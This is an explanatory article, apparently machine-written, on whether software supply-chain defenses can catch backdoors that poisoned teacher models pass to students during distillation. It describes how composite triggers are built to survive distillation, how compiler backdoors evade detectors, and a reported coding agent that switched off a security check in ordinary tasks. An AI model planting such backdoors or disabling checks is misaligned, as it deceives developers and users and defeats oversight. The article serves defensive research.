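# Compiler-trojan defenses applied to poisoned teacher models in distillation

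## Compiler trojans, poisoned teachers and the three software defenses

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into an executable, the file that a computer runs. People can review source code, but hardly anyone reads a large executable. An attacker can exploit this with a compiler trojan, altering the compiler's own executable so that it inserts malicious code into the programs it translates. Reviewing those programs' source code does not reveal the malicious code.

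Distillation, a routine way of building small language models, is open to a similar attack. A developer has a large model (the teacher) answer a set of prompts and trains a smaller model (the student) on the answers. The prompts and answers together are called the transfer corpus. The developer often did not train the teacher and cannot tell how it behaves on every input, so the student may inherit tampering that the developer has not noticed. Software engineers have known of the compiler problem for half a century, and their defenses include reproducible builds, diverse double-compiling and provenance attestation. How well these defenses protect a student depends on how closely training a model resembles compiling a program.

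### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made the attack famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He builds it from two harmless parts. The first is a program that prints its own source code. Such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra text.

The other ingredient is that a compiler written in the language it compiles can keep a fact in its executable after the fact has been removed from its source. The C compiler, for example, is written in C. Suppose a programmer wants it to understand a new symbol, "\v", for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler does not know the symbol, so the programmer first writes the character's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v". The number no longer appears in the source,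 but every later compiler still handles "\v" correctly because the executable that compiles it already contains the value.

Thompson used the same method to insert malicious code. He changed the compiler to look for a pattern in the source of "login", the Unix program that checks passwords. When it found the pattern, the compiler produced a version of "login" that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this change, so he added a second pattern, which matched the source of the compiler itself. When the compiler found that pattern, it used the self-copying trick to insert both pieces of malicious code into the new compiler. Thompson compiled this modified source once with a normal compiler, installed the result as the official compiler, and then removed the malicious code from the source. Anyone who later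 recompiled the clean source still had to use the tampered executable, which detected the compiler's source and put both pieces back.

According to Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), Thompson used the attack against another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. His version also altered the disassembler, the tool that displays an executable's instructions, to hide the evidence.

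The idea was ten years older. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell published a security evaluation of Multics, an operating system the US Air Force was using. They pointed out that malicious code patched into an executable disappears when somebody recompiles the program, but a trap door in the compiler would survive even a recompilation of the entire system. The compiler for PL/I, the language of most of Multics, could detect when it was translating one of the system's most privileged modules and add the malicious code there. Since the compiler was also written in PL/I, the trap door could maintain itself. Karger and Schell did not build it, but they estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as the break-ins they had carried out. Thompson remembered reading about the possibility but could not find the report again, so he cited it as an "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and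 Schell (2002) confirm in *Thirty Years Later* that the document was theirs.

Wheeler describes the attack in terms of triggers (the conditions under which something malicious happens), payloads (the code that does it) and non-discovery (victims' inability to tell whether anyone has tampered with the executable). To be worthwhile, the attack needs at least two triggers, one for a program the attacker wants to control, such as "login", and another for the compiler, to carry the attack into the next version. This makes the attack somewhat fragile. If the compiler's source changes so much that the compiler trigger no longer matches, the next recompilation yields a clean compiler, ending the attack. An attacker can guard against this by planting many narrow triggers, so defenders should not rely on this fragility.

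### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and higher values flatten them, so unlikely tokens count for more.

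The simplest form of distillation trains the student only on text the teacher generated. The loss, which training reduces, is the cross-entropy, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher generated. This works even when the teacher is available only through a company's interface that returns nothing but its answers. It also discards a lot of information, because the text records one token per position and not the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives.

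A developer who can read the teacher's logits can train the student to match the teacher's whole output distribution. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to token *i*. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The comparison only makes sense over tokens that both models have, which is a practical problem even within one model family. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled a Gemma teacher whose output vocabulary had 64 more slots than its student's, so they had to compute the divergence over the shared part.

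Their loss is half cross-entropy and half KL divergence, with the KL temperature set to 2. An example with invented numbers shows what each half does. A prompt asks for the capital of France, and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher has a hidden tendency to refuse, which shows here only as a raised score for "Sorry".

| Token | Teacher's logit | Student's logit | Teacher's probability at *T* = 2 | Student's probability at *T* = 2 | Student's probability at *T* = 1 |
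|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.576 | 0.787 |
| Sorry | 2 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.212 | 0.107 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.212 | 0.107 |

The teacher outputs "Paris". The cross-entropy is −ln 0.787 = 0.240. The KL divergence is 0.665 ln(0.665/0.576) + 0.245 ln(0.245/0.212) + 0.090 ln(0.090/0.212) = 0.054. The mixed loss for this token is 0.5 × 0.240 + 0.5 × 0.054 = 0.147.

The direction in which each half of the loss pushes the student matters more than the total. The cross-entropy pushes "Sorry" and "Lyon" down equally, because the text contains neither. The KL term pushes "Lyon" down but "Sorry" up, towards the teacher's value. In one small step on these scores, the combined loss lowers "Sorry" only about half as much as "Lyon", which leaves the student slightly more likely to refuse than to name the wrong city, even though a reader would not find "Sorry" anywhere in the transfer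 corpus. (Many implementations also multiply the KL term by *T*², which would strengthen the effect.) *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) finds that planted refusals transfer weakly through text and substantially more through logits.

In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher scores them during training. There is then no fixed set of teacher-written answers to store or review, and the developer relies on the teacher throughout training.

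### Backdoors and the places to plant them

A backdoor is a behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise the model behaves normally. The trigger can be as crude as a rare string, such as the letters "tq", which Sumit and colleagues used to make their teachers refuse harmless requests. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) builds a trigger that is harder to notice from several tokens that each appear often in ordinary distillation data.

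A poisoned teacher partly resembles Thompson's compiler. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, divide his attack into four roles: a transformation (compiling), recognition of the right input (the source pattern), implantation of the malicious code, and a "successor edge", the step at which the compiler compiles the next compiler. In distillation, training is the transformation, and its updates to the student's weights do the implanting. A successor edge exists whenever somebody uses the student to teach another model. Recognition seems to have no counterpart, because a teacher does not have to detect that somebody is distilling it. Any transfer happens through its usual answers and scores.

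That spares the attacker some work, but it also makes success uncertain. Thompson's compiler inserted its code every time the pattern matched, whereas a student may or may not learn a backdoor, depending on the trigger, the corpus and the two models. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found the same uncertainty in a related case, AI coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools after testing themselves on a benchmark. They supplied a benchmark of web-fetching tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off a security check. One agent went on to switch the check off in ordinary tasks. Another did so only after the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, which a real attacker could not have done.

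(Thompson's attack also applies to machine learning in a quite literal way. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* describes a compiler that plants a backdoor in a model while compiling it. There the culprit is an ordinary piece of software, and no teacher is involved.)

An attacker can tamper with a distillation in three places. The most obvious is the teacher's weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behavior. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) assumes an attacker who builds a poisoned teacher and offers it on a third party's platform, where developers download it in good faith. A patient analyst could have found the extra instructions in the executable of Thompson's compiler. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025), which extends his warning to models that write code, argues that a hidden rule is harder to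 find in weights because it need not correspond to any particular instruction.

An attacker can also publish prompts that contain the trigger, and a developer who gathers prompts from public sources may collect some of them. These prompts do little harm if the teacher is clean, because it answers them normally, but a poisoned teacher gives the planted answer, and the student then trains on the trigger paired with the planted behavior. One supplier may control both the teacher and the prompts, because some publishers release a model together with data for distilling it.

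Lastly, anyone who can edit the stored corpus of recorded responses can write the planted answers in directly, even if the teacher is clean. Sumit and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these cases. In the main condition, the attacker controls the teacher and 150 of the 3,000 prompts, but none of the responses. For comparison, they trained students without a teacher on the same prompts, using the fixed refusal as the answer to the 150 triggered prompts and human-written answers for the rest. This corresponds to an attacker who writes whole prompt–response pairs. In two of the three model families, when the trigger always stood at the end of the request, those 150 pairs implanted the backdoor about as well as a poisoned teacher did.

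A developer who vets only the teacher can therefore still end up with a backdoored student. No single check covers all the cases. Rerunning the teacher on the same prompts would expose a response that someone had edited afterwards, provided the teacher gives the same output each time, but it would not expose a poisoned teacher, which would produce the planted answer again.

### What each software defense checks

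**Reproducible builds** let people check whether a file matches its source code. A build is the process that turns source code into finished files. The Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. People verify this by comparing digests, cryptographic hashes that identify a file by its exact contents. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* adds that several independent parties can each rebuild a file and agree on the correct result, so that any copy that differs looks suspect. This catches an attacker who breaks into one company's build server. It does not catch Thompson's attack, because the build environment includes the compiler, and everyone who rebuilds with his compiler gets the same tampered file and the same digest.

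**Diverse double-compiling** checks a compiler's executable for a trojan that is absent from its source code. Henry Spencer posted the idea in 1998, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed it and proved that it works under stated assumptions. The defender needs the suspect compiler's source and a second, independent compiler. The defender first compiles the source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source prescribes, though its bits will differ from those of the suspect executable because different compilers choose different instructions. The defender then uses the new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no trojan and was built from its own source, the final output matches its executable bit for bit. (If an older, different compiler built the suspect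 one, the first step uses that older compiler's source.) The second compiler may be slow, and may even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this result.

A **provenance attestation** is a signed statement of what went into a file, which process produced it and who ran that process. The signer binds the statement to the file's digest so that nobody can attach it to a different file. Standards grade such statements by how much they guarantee. The in-toto framework, for example, is used to attest that each build step ran as intended and that files were not modified between steps. Attestation is the least demanding of these defenses because nobody has to repeat the build, but the reader has to trust the signer. The subtitle of Thompson's lecture similarly suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than any assurance that a program is clean.

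The attack by Malka and colleagues gets past all of these without touching a compiler. They targeted NixOS, a version of Linux, and tampered with its copy of "strip", a small tool that removes surplus information from finished executables. Because it takes a compiler to build a compiler, any such system has to start from a few ready-made executables, called the bootstrap seed. The NixOS seed holds roughly twenty programs. The tampered "strip" in the seed infected each later "strip" that the system built from clean source, along with other programs. In a complete graphical installer, 3,790 of the 3,791 programs that could run from the command line carried the infection. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions switch "strip" off.

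A rebuild from the same seed reproduces this infection exactly. Diverse double-compiling changes the compiler but uses the same tampered "strip" on both sides of the comparison, so the infection doesn't show up as a difference. An attestation that every build step ran as intended would be true even though the output is infected. One response is to make the seed small enough for people to check. The GNU Guix project has reduced its binary seed to a few hundred bytes and builds everything else from auditable source.

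### Counterparts in distillation

To apply any of these defenses to a student, a developer has to decide what counts as the compiler, the source, the executable and the seed. Wheeler's definitions give some guidance. A compiler is an executable that translates source code into an executable. Source code is a representation of a program that a compiler can translate and people can typically read. An executable corresponds to its source if, on a correctly working machine, it always behaves as the source specifies. Readability matters to the reproducible-builds community too. Notes from Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, where participants discussed revising the community's definition, mention "human verifiable inputs".

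The comparison also has to include the base model, the pretrained model from which a developer fine-tunes a teacher or a student. Because of it, the student's training rarely starts from scratch. In the table, "doubtful" marks a pairing for which there is another strong candidate.

| In software | Closest counterpart in distillation | Other candidate | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The teacher | The training program that updates the student's weights | Doubtful |
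| Source | The transfer corpus, with the training code and settings | The prompts, training code and settings, without the teacher's responses | Doubtful |
| Executable | The student's weights | None | Close |
| Bootstrap seed | The base models of teacher and student | The finished teacher, where nobody outside its maker can retrain it | Doubtful |

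## What diverse double-compiling proves and which premises a teacher breaks

Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling to catch Thompson's attack, so it is the natural defense to try on a poisoned teacher. A developer would replace the second compiler with a second, independent teacher and check whether the results agree. Wheeler stated his method's assumptions formally, so we can examine whether each one still holds for a teacher.

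### The procedure and its two theorems

Wheeler calls the suspect compiler executable *cA* and its source code *sA*. The parent compiler, which produced *cA*, has executable *cP* and source code *sP*. The parent is often an older version of the same compiler. Many compilers compile themselves, and then *sP* and *sA* are identical. The independent compiler, which Wheeler calls "trusted", is *cT*.

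If compile(*s*, *c*) stands for the file that compiler *c* produces from source *s*, the defender makes two files:

stage1 = compile(*sP*, *cT*)

stage2 = compile(*sA*, stage1)

The defender then compares stage2 with *cA* bit for bit. Wheeler advises first rebuilding *cA* the way its makers say they did, as compile(*sA*, *cP*), without the independent compiler. If this does not reproduce *cA*, the defender probably lacks some detail of the original build, and a later mismatch would be weak evidence of tampering. Wheeler likens this check to the control in an experiment.

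Two theorems establish what the comparison shows. According to the correspondence theorem, if stage2 and *cA* are identical, then *cA* does exactly what *sA* specifies. The proof assumes that *cT* translates *sP* accurately, so stage1 behaves as *sP* specifies. It also assumes that *sP* describes a compiler that translates *sA* accurately, so stage2 behaves as *sA* specifies. Since *cA* is identical to stage2, it behaves that way too.

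This would be of little use if the two files never matched. Wheeler also proves an always-equal theorem: if nobody has tampered with the compilers and *cA* was built as its makers claim, stage2 and *cA* are always identical. A mismatch therefore means that at least one assumption is false, though it does not show which. An automated theorem prover found both proofs, and a separate program checked every step.

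| Assumption | Correspondence theorem | Always-equal theorem |
|---|---|---|
| *cT* translates *sP* accurately | Needed | Needed |
| *sP* describes a compiler that translates *sA* accurately | Needed | Not needed |
| The defender carried out both stages as described | Needed | Needed |
| The compiler that *sP* describes is deterministic and portable when it translates *sA* | Not needed | Needed |
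| *cP* corresponds to *sP* | Not needed | Needed |
| *cA* came from compiling *sA* with *cP* | Not needed | Needed |
| Nobody has tampered with the comparison or with the copies compared | Needed | Needed |

The independent compiler is the obvious weak point. Silva and Pereira (2025), in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, object that the backdoor may survive if both compilers are compromised. Wheeler accepts this but argues that the odds favor the defender, because the attacker would have to plant code with exactly the same effect in every compiler the defender might choose, before the defender chooses. The defender can repeat the test with several compilers, use one older than the suspect compiler, or write one and keep it private. Wheeler compares the resulting confidence to that of a legal proof rather than a mathematical one.

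### Why the two routes converge

Wheeler uses a C program that prints the result of 2 + 2 to explain how the always-equal theorem can hold even though two different compilers rarely turn the same source into the same file. Two correct C compilers will produce different executables from the program, but both will print 4.

Suppose the program is itself a compiler. The original toolchain compiled *sP* into *cP*, and the independent compiler, *cT*, compiles the same source into stage1. These two files have different bytes but the same function, so they must produce the same executable when they compile *sA*, just as both small programs had to print 4. The peculiarities of *cT* affect the bytes of stage1 but not the executable that stage1 produces, so *cT* does not have to be deterministic. It could produce a different stage1 on every run, as long as each was a correct translation.

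The compiler described by *sP* has to meet a stricter standard because the defender compares its output. It must not depend on anything the programming language leaves open. Wheeler's example is a program that reads a whole number and adds one. Every correct version prints 6 when given 5, but correct versions may print different results when given 2,147,483,648, because the C standard guarantees only 16 bits for the program's number type.

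The argument rests on functional equivalence, which means that two programs always produce the same output from the same input. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. If one existed, two programs could each run it on the pair and then behave differently if the result was "equivalent" and alike if it was "different". Diverse double-compiling avoids this problem because the defender only has *cP* and stage1 translate one source, *sA*, and compares the two resulting files, without having to establish that *cP* and stage1 agree on every possible input.

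Silva and Pereira avoid the problem differently, by computing one number from the source and another from the executable. The numbers match if the executable contains exactly the source's statements, in the right order. This works for a restricted version of C because the compiler turns each construct into a known sequence of instructions. Nobody can identify which weights correspond to a given sentence in a transfer corpus, so the method has no obvious equivalent for a student model.

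### The demonstrations

Wheeler tested the method on real compilers, beginning with tcc, a small C compiler, and using the much larger GCC as the independent compiler. The first comparison failed although nobody had tampered with anything. He traced the failure to two faults in tcc. A bug in its handling of certain small numbers made tcc choose longer instructions than necessary when it compiled itself. It also stored a 10-byte number in a 12-byte space and never set the last two bytes. After he worked around both faults, the files matched exactly.

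To test the method on a real attack, he used two small Lisp compilers by Goerigk, one correct and the other carrying a Thompson-style attack on a "login" program. The result of the double compilation matched the correct executable and differed from the corrupted one. The differences included code that looked specifically for the login program, which serves no purpose in a legitimate compiler.

The largest test was on GCC. A colleague of Wheeler's first tried to regenerate the GCC executable that came with Fedora Linux, but failed because the distributor had not recorded everything about the original build. Wheeler therefore built a new executable of GCC 3.0.4 as the suspect compiler and used Intel's C compiler as the independent one. GCC embeds the name of its working directory in the executable, so he had to use the same name in both builds. He also had to correct the build procedure, which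 reused one library from an earlier stage although the documentation implied that it recompiled everything. The resulting executables were then identical bit for bit.

Skrimstad (2018), in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, planted a self-replicating attack in the Go compiler and detected it with three starting compilers instead of two. With two starting compilers, a mismatch shows only that something is wrong. Adding a third can identify the compiler that inserted the attack, because its result disagrees with the other two.

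In all these cases the method was extremely sensitive, and two unset bytes were enough to make the comparison fail. It was still usable because an engineer could trace every harmless difference to a cause and remove it.

### A second teacher in place of a second compiler

Suppose a developer suspects teacher A and has an independent teacher B. The closest imitation of Wheeler's procedure treats the prompts as the source code. B answers the prompts, and the developer trains a stage-1 student on the answers. This student answers the same prompts, and the developer trains a stage-2 student on those answers. The suspect student must also come from two rounds, starting with A, so that both lines of students have the same length.

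A few of Wheeler's assumptions also hold for distillation. A student's weights are a file, so the developer can compare two students' weights as easily as two executables. The developer also knows how its own students were produced, because it ran the training.

The assumption of accurate translation is harder to apply. The definition of C determines what a program that adds 2 and 2 must print, but a teacher asked to name a cat has many equally good answers. Two teachers that make no mistakes will agree on some prompts, such as sums with a fixed answer format or texts to be sorted under a fixed list of labels. But because the right answers to these prompts are so well defined, the developer can often check them with an ordinary program and does not need B.

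The requirement on the independent compiler is also much stricter in distillation. Wheeler's *cT* can be slow and primitive because *sP* contains everything that determines how stage1 will behave. A prompt contains very little of its answer, and the teacher's weights supply the rest, so B must be about as capable as A. One reason Wheeler gives for not using the trusted compiler for everything is that it may be too slow or too limited for daily work. This reason hardly applies to B, because a developer with a capable teacher it trusted could distill from that teacher directly.

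Diverse double-compiling also requires the parent's source code. To test A itself, the developer therefore needs the data, code and base model used to make A, but publishers often release a teacher's weights without the training data.

Two clean teachers are not functionally equivalent, so their students would differ even if training were fully deterministic. Hardware adds another source of variation, since rounding differences between kinds of hardware can change the result of a training run.

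In a toy case with invented numbers, teachers A and B are both clean. Each always outputs its most likely token, so its answer to a given prompt never changes. Their answers match word for word on 2,940 of 3,000 prompts and differ only in phrasing on the other 60. For example, A writes "The capital of France is Paris" and B writes "Paris is the capital of France". The developer trains one student on each set of answers, using the same base model, code, random numbers and prompt order, on a machine that introduces no variation.

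At each training step, the program takes a batch of pairs, say 30, and computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would alter the average loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. While the batches contain only shared answers, the two students stay identical to the last bit. If the prompts are in random order, the chance that the first ten batches contain none of the 60 prompts whose answers differ is about 1 in 600.

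Consider the first batch that contains one of them, and a single weight that stands at 0.5 in both students. The 29 shared pairs contribute gradients that add up to 5.8. The remaining pair contributes 0.2 with A's wording and −0.4 with B's. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.1, the new values are:

Student of A: 0.5 − 0.1 × (5.8 + 0.2) / 30 = 0.480

Student of B: 0.5 − 0.1 × (5.8 − 0.4) / 30 = 0.482

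After this, even identical batches generally produce different updates, because the program computes the gradients from different weights. The finished files will have different digests.

Suppose A is poisoned and the 60 answers differ because A gave planted ones. The digests differ again, so the developer gets the same result whether A is clean or poisoned and learns nothing about tampering. Wheeler's always-equal theorem no longer holds, because the files differ in the first case even though neither route involves tampering. The correspondence theorem becomes useless because it requires a match, which never occurs.

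The second round of distillation does not make the two lines match. With compilers, *cP* and stage1 have different bytes but the same function, so they produce the same output when they compile *sA*. The two students differ in their bytes and also, if only slightly, in their answers, which the next students learn from. Adding a third teacher, as Skrimstad does with compilers, does not help either, because three clean teachers would produce three different students and no majority.

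Comparing the answers themselves would be more useful. Sixty pairs of sentences are quick to read, and planted answers could stand out, as the login code did in Wheeler's Lisp listing. In the experiments by Sumit and colleagues, a clean second teacher would have answered the harmless requests that the poisoned teacher refused.

But 60 differences is an optimistic estimate, because two separately trained models rarely phrase an open-ended answer identically. The developer would probably have to judge the content of nearly all 3,000 pairs. If the student learns from logits, the developer must compare long lists of numbers, almost all of them different. The comparison also covers only the prompts in the corpus and detects only tampering that a reader can recognize.

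One could instead treat the program that trains the student as the compiler and the complete transfer corpus, including the teacher's responses, as the source. The independent compiler would then be a second training program written by other people. If the two programs ever produced identical weights, the developer could be confident that the weights came from that corpus and that neither program had added anything. This would not reveal a poisoned teacher, because the teacher's responses are part of the source. Wheeler says explicitly that his method does not show whether source code is free of malicious code, so somebody still has to review it. He also warns that an attacker can write harmful source code that looks innocent. A transfer corpus may be harder to review than a program, since no single line has to contain the attack.

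### Looser comparisons and the software below the model

If a developer can't produce identical files, they might accept identical behavior instead. Wheeler considers inexact comparison for cases such as timestamps embedded in a file. He concludes that it is possible, but that showing the remaining differences are harmless can be extremely difficult when an adversary may have chosen them. Research on deep-learning compilers, which turn a trained model into a faster version for a particular kind of chip, illustrates the difficulty.

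Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, distinguish three degrees of agreement between a model and its compiled version. They define them for classifiers, models that assign an input to one of several categories:

- Semantic equivalence: both versions give the same numerical scores on every possible input.
- Decision equivalence: the scores may differ, but both versions choose the same category on every possible input.
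- Observable decision equivalence: both versions choose the same category on a finite sample of inputs.

The researchers compiled three image classifiers with three widely used compilers, on two kinds of hardware, and compared the versions on 100 randomly chosen inputs. The scores never matched exactly, but they differed by less than one millionth, and the versions always chose the same category. Compilation thus achieved observable decision equivalence but not semantic equivalence. Two clean teachers often produce different text on ordinary prompts, so they lack even observable decision equivalence.

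Chen and colleagues then showed that an attacker can exploit these tiny differences. They prepared six image classifiers in which a trigger had no effect before compilation. Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation with unmodified compilers, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen category in 96.6 to 100 percent of cases. On inputs without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled versions agreed at least 99.9 percent of the time, so testing for agreement on ordinary inputs would not have revealed the backdoor.

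The attack can also target a single combination of compiler and hardware. In one test by Chen and colleagues, the trigger worked 99.8 percent of the time on the targeted combination and about 11 percent of the time on the five others, which is roughly chance for a task with ten categories. A check run on one of the other combinations would therefore miss the backdoor. Further training of the affected models weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. In one model, the trigger's success rate fell from 100 to 24 percent, compared with 10 percent in a clean model.

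They also tested 100 popular Hugging Face models that nobody had tampered with, and in 31 of them found patterns that reliably changed the model's decision after compilation. This result is weaker than the planted attack because the patterns covered a large part of the image and the researchers found them by searching for inputs on which the model was almost undecided. The planted attack also worked on text classifiers. None of these tests involved a model that writes text, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a typical student.

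Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, had earlier tested a malicious compiler that inserted a backdoor into the model it compiled. The backdoor worked every time the trigger appeared and had no effect on other inputs. Inspecting the training data or the weights before compilation would not have revealed it, because it was in neither. Clifford and colleagues argue that defenders can reliably detect some backdoors only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. They conclude that a user needs to know the provenance of everything in the pipeline, from the data to the hardware specification. The blog Light Blue Touchpaper adds the order of the training data to this list, because earlier work had shown that an attacker can subvert a model through that order alone.

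A developer could therefore choose a clean teacher, train a clean student and still deploy a backdoored program. Comparing students made with different teachers would not catch this, because the attack comes later, when somebody compiles the student.

### When both sides of the comparison share a tool

The attack on NixOS by Malka and colleagues also comes from a tool that runs after the compiler. The tampered "strip" infected almost every program in the graphical installer, which contained 1,199 packages, but the build finished without a failure. The researchers then ran the distribution's own functional tests, which start a complete virtual machine, operate graphical programs and install the system from scratch, and every test passed.

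They identify three conditions that allow a tool to keep such an attack going:

- The system trusts a ready-made copy of the tool before it can build the tool from source. NixOS includes "strip" in its bootstrap seed.
- An earlier copy of the tool modifies each newly built copy. NixOS runs "strip" on finished programs, and these include the next "strip".
- The modified copy later does the same job. Each later stage of the NixOS build uses the "strip" from an earlier stage.

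Malka and colleagues checked nearly forty other tools in the NixOS seed. One, patchelf, also meets all three conditions. It adjusts finished programs so that they can find their libraries. Two tools that copy files into place might meet the conditions too, depending on how a package installs its programs. Tools such as make, which runs the build commands, do not meet them because they do not normally rewrite finished programs.

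Diverse double-compiling misses the attack because the tampered "strip" receives identical files on both sides of the comparison and alters them identically, so the outputs still match. Wheeler foresaw this problem and proposed widening the definition of "compiler" to include every suspect tool, up to the whole operating system if necessary. The defender then needs the source code for everything included and a separate, trusted environment to rebuild it in.

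Distillation offers many opportunities for this kind of cancellation. If two companies fine-tune their teachers from the same downloaded base model, and that model has a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, both teachers may give the planted answer when the trigger appears. A developer who compares their answers to those inputs will then see agreement. The student's base model is another shared component, because every student in the comparison starts from it.

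Wheeler's remedy would be to replace these components too. With software, this takes effort but keeps the comparison valid, because the source code still determines what the result must do. With models, each replacement adds differences unrelated to any trojan. A developer who changes the teacher's base model, the student's base model and the prompts makes the two sides more independent but loses most of the reason to expect them to agree.

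A teacher easily meets the first of the three conditions, because the developer uses the teacher's finished weights from the start and often nobody outside the teacher's maker can rebuild them. It meets the second only in part, because it does not write into the student directly and a backdoor may fail to transfer. It meets the third only if someone uses the student to teach another model, and even then each model can pass on only what it has learned.

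Long chains are also vulnerable to what Wheeler, writing about compilers, calls a "pop-up" attack. An attacker adds self-perpetuating code to one version of the source and removes it from the next. The compiler remains infected, but a reviewer who reads only the earliest and latest versions finds nothing. Similarly, a maker could train one generation of a model on poisoned data and the next on that model's answers to clean prompts. Records for the last generation would contain no poisoned prompts. Wheeler's safest advice is to test every release before anyone uses it to build another, which for models means examining every generation in the chain.

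### A smaller seed

Bootstrappable builds address the problem by shrinking the seed, as GNU Guix has done. Malka and colleagues also mention Camlboot, which does something similar for the programming language OCaml. Its developers stack several simple implementations and check the result with diverse compilation. The seed of such a chain would not contain a ready-made "strip", so an attacker could not hide the tampered one there.

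In distillation, the seed is usually a base model, and using one with a tenth of the weights hardly makes it easier to check. A person can work out what a few hundred bytes of instructions do, but the weights of even a small language model are a long list of numbers with no instructions to follow.

A developer can start from something people can audit. Before training, a model's weights are normally random numbers, and a short program can regenerate them from a published starting value. A developer who trained its own base model from such a starting point would not depend on anybody's finished weights, but the training data would be hard to audit. In the Guix chain, the material above the seed is source code, which programmers wrote for people to read. A base model learns from far more text than any group of reviewers could read, and some of this text may be the output of other models, which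 would make the developer depend on those models' weights again.

Even if a developer could verify a small model, they could not easily copy Camlboot by using it to train larger ones. A simple compiler can build a sophisticated one because the sophistication comes from the source code, but each larger student would need new data from elsewhere to gain knowledge that its smaller teacher lacks. Somebody would have to vet that data too.

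Developers can still apply a more modest version of the idea by preferring base models whose makers publish the starting value, the training code and the complete data, and by avoiding teachers that were themselves distilled from undocumented models. The seed would still be too large to audit the way Guix's can be. But there would be fewer unexplained files between the student and material that outsiders can at least sample and search, and an outsider with enough computing power could try to repeat the training.

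## Experiments on whether a teacher's backdoor reaches its student

To test whether a student picks up its teacher's backdoor, researchers have planted backdoors in teachers, trained students on them and measured how often the students show the planted behavior. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the behavior, and a false trigger rate, which is the same share for inputs without the trigger. A student has inherited the backdoor if its attack success rate is well above its false trigger rate. If both rates are high, the student has learned the behavior but not to limit it to inputs with the trigger.

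### When the prompts are clean

In the simplest case, a developer distills a poisoned teacher on public prompts that the attacker has not touched. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* tests this case with six known backdoors in Llama 2 models. Each backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, and most of the triggers are strings that people rarely type, such as "BadMagic" or "SUDO". The researchers had each teacher respond to Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and trained a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the teacher's logits. They then tested every model on 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and had another language model judge the responses.

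With the trigger present, the SUDO teacher complied with 93 percent of the requests, and the other five teachers complied with 10 to 37 percent. No student exceeded 6 percent, and three of the six complied no more often with the trigger than without it. Five of the backdoors were weak even in the teachers, so their failure to transfer proves little. The SUDO result is better evidence, because the rate fell from 93 percent in the teacher to 2 percent in the student. The backdoors probably failed to transfer because the triggers hardly ever occur in Alpaca, so the teachers behaved normally on its prompts and the students had nothing unusual to learn.

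An attacker who expects distillation can build a composite trigger from words that are common in the prompts but rarely appear together. For Alpaca, the researchers used "following", "given" and "sentence", which each occur in thousands of the dataset's instructions but occur together in only 128. The teacher learns to misbehave when it sees all three. Any one of the words alone slightly raises the logits of the planted behavior without changing the teacher's answer. A student trained on those logits learns the small shifts from thousands of ordinary prompts, and when all three words appear, the combined shifts can be enough to change the student's answer.

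The main test used a Llama 3.1 teacher with 8 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 student with 3 billion. The teacher's backdoor made it comply with harmful requests in one version and answer in French in the other. After distillation on Alpaca, the student complied with 24 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and 2 percent without it. In the French version, it answered in French 63 percent of the time with the trigger and 2 percent without it.

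The attacker does not have to guess the developer's prompts exactly. With the Alpaca trigger, 50 percent of triggered requests produced French answers after distillation on programming prompts, but only 13 percent after distillation on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. The harmful version's success rate dropped to 8 or 9 percent on both, but its rate on ShareGPT rose to 60 percent when the attacker drew trigger words from all three collections.

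To test the explanation, the researchers removed every Alpaca prompt that contained any of the three words, then gradually put them back. The backdoor transferred more strongly as more prompts were restored. Most of the effect came from prompts that contained exactly one of the words, not from the 128 prompts that contained the full trigger.

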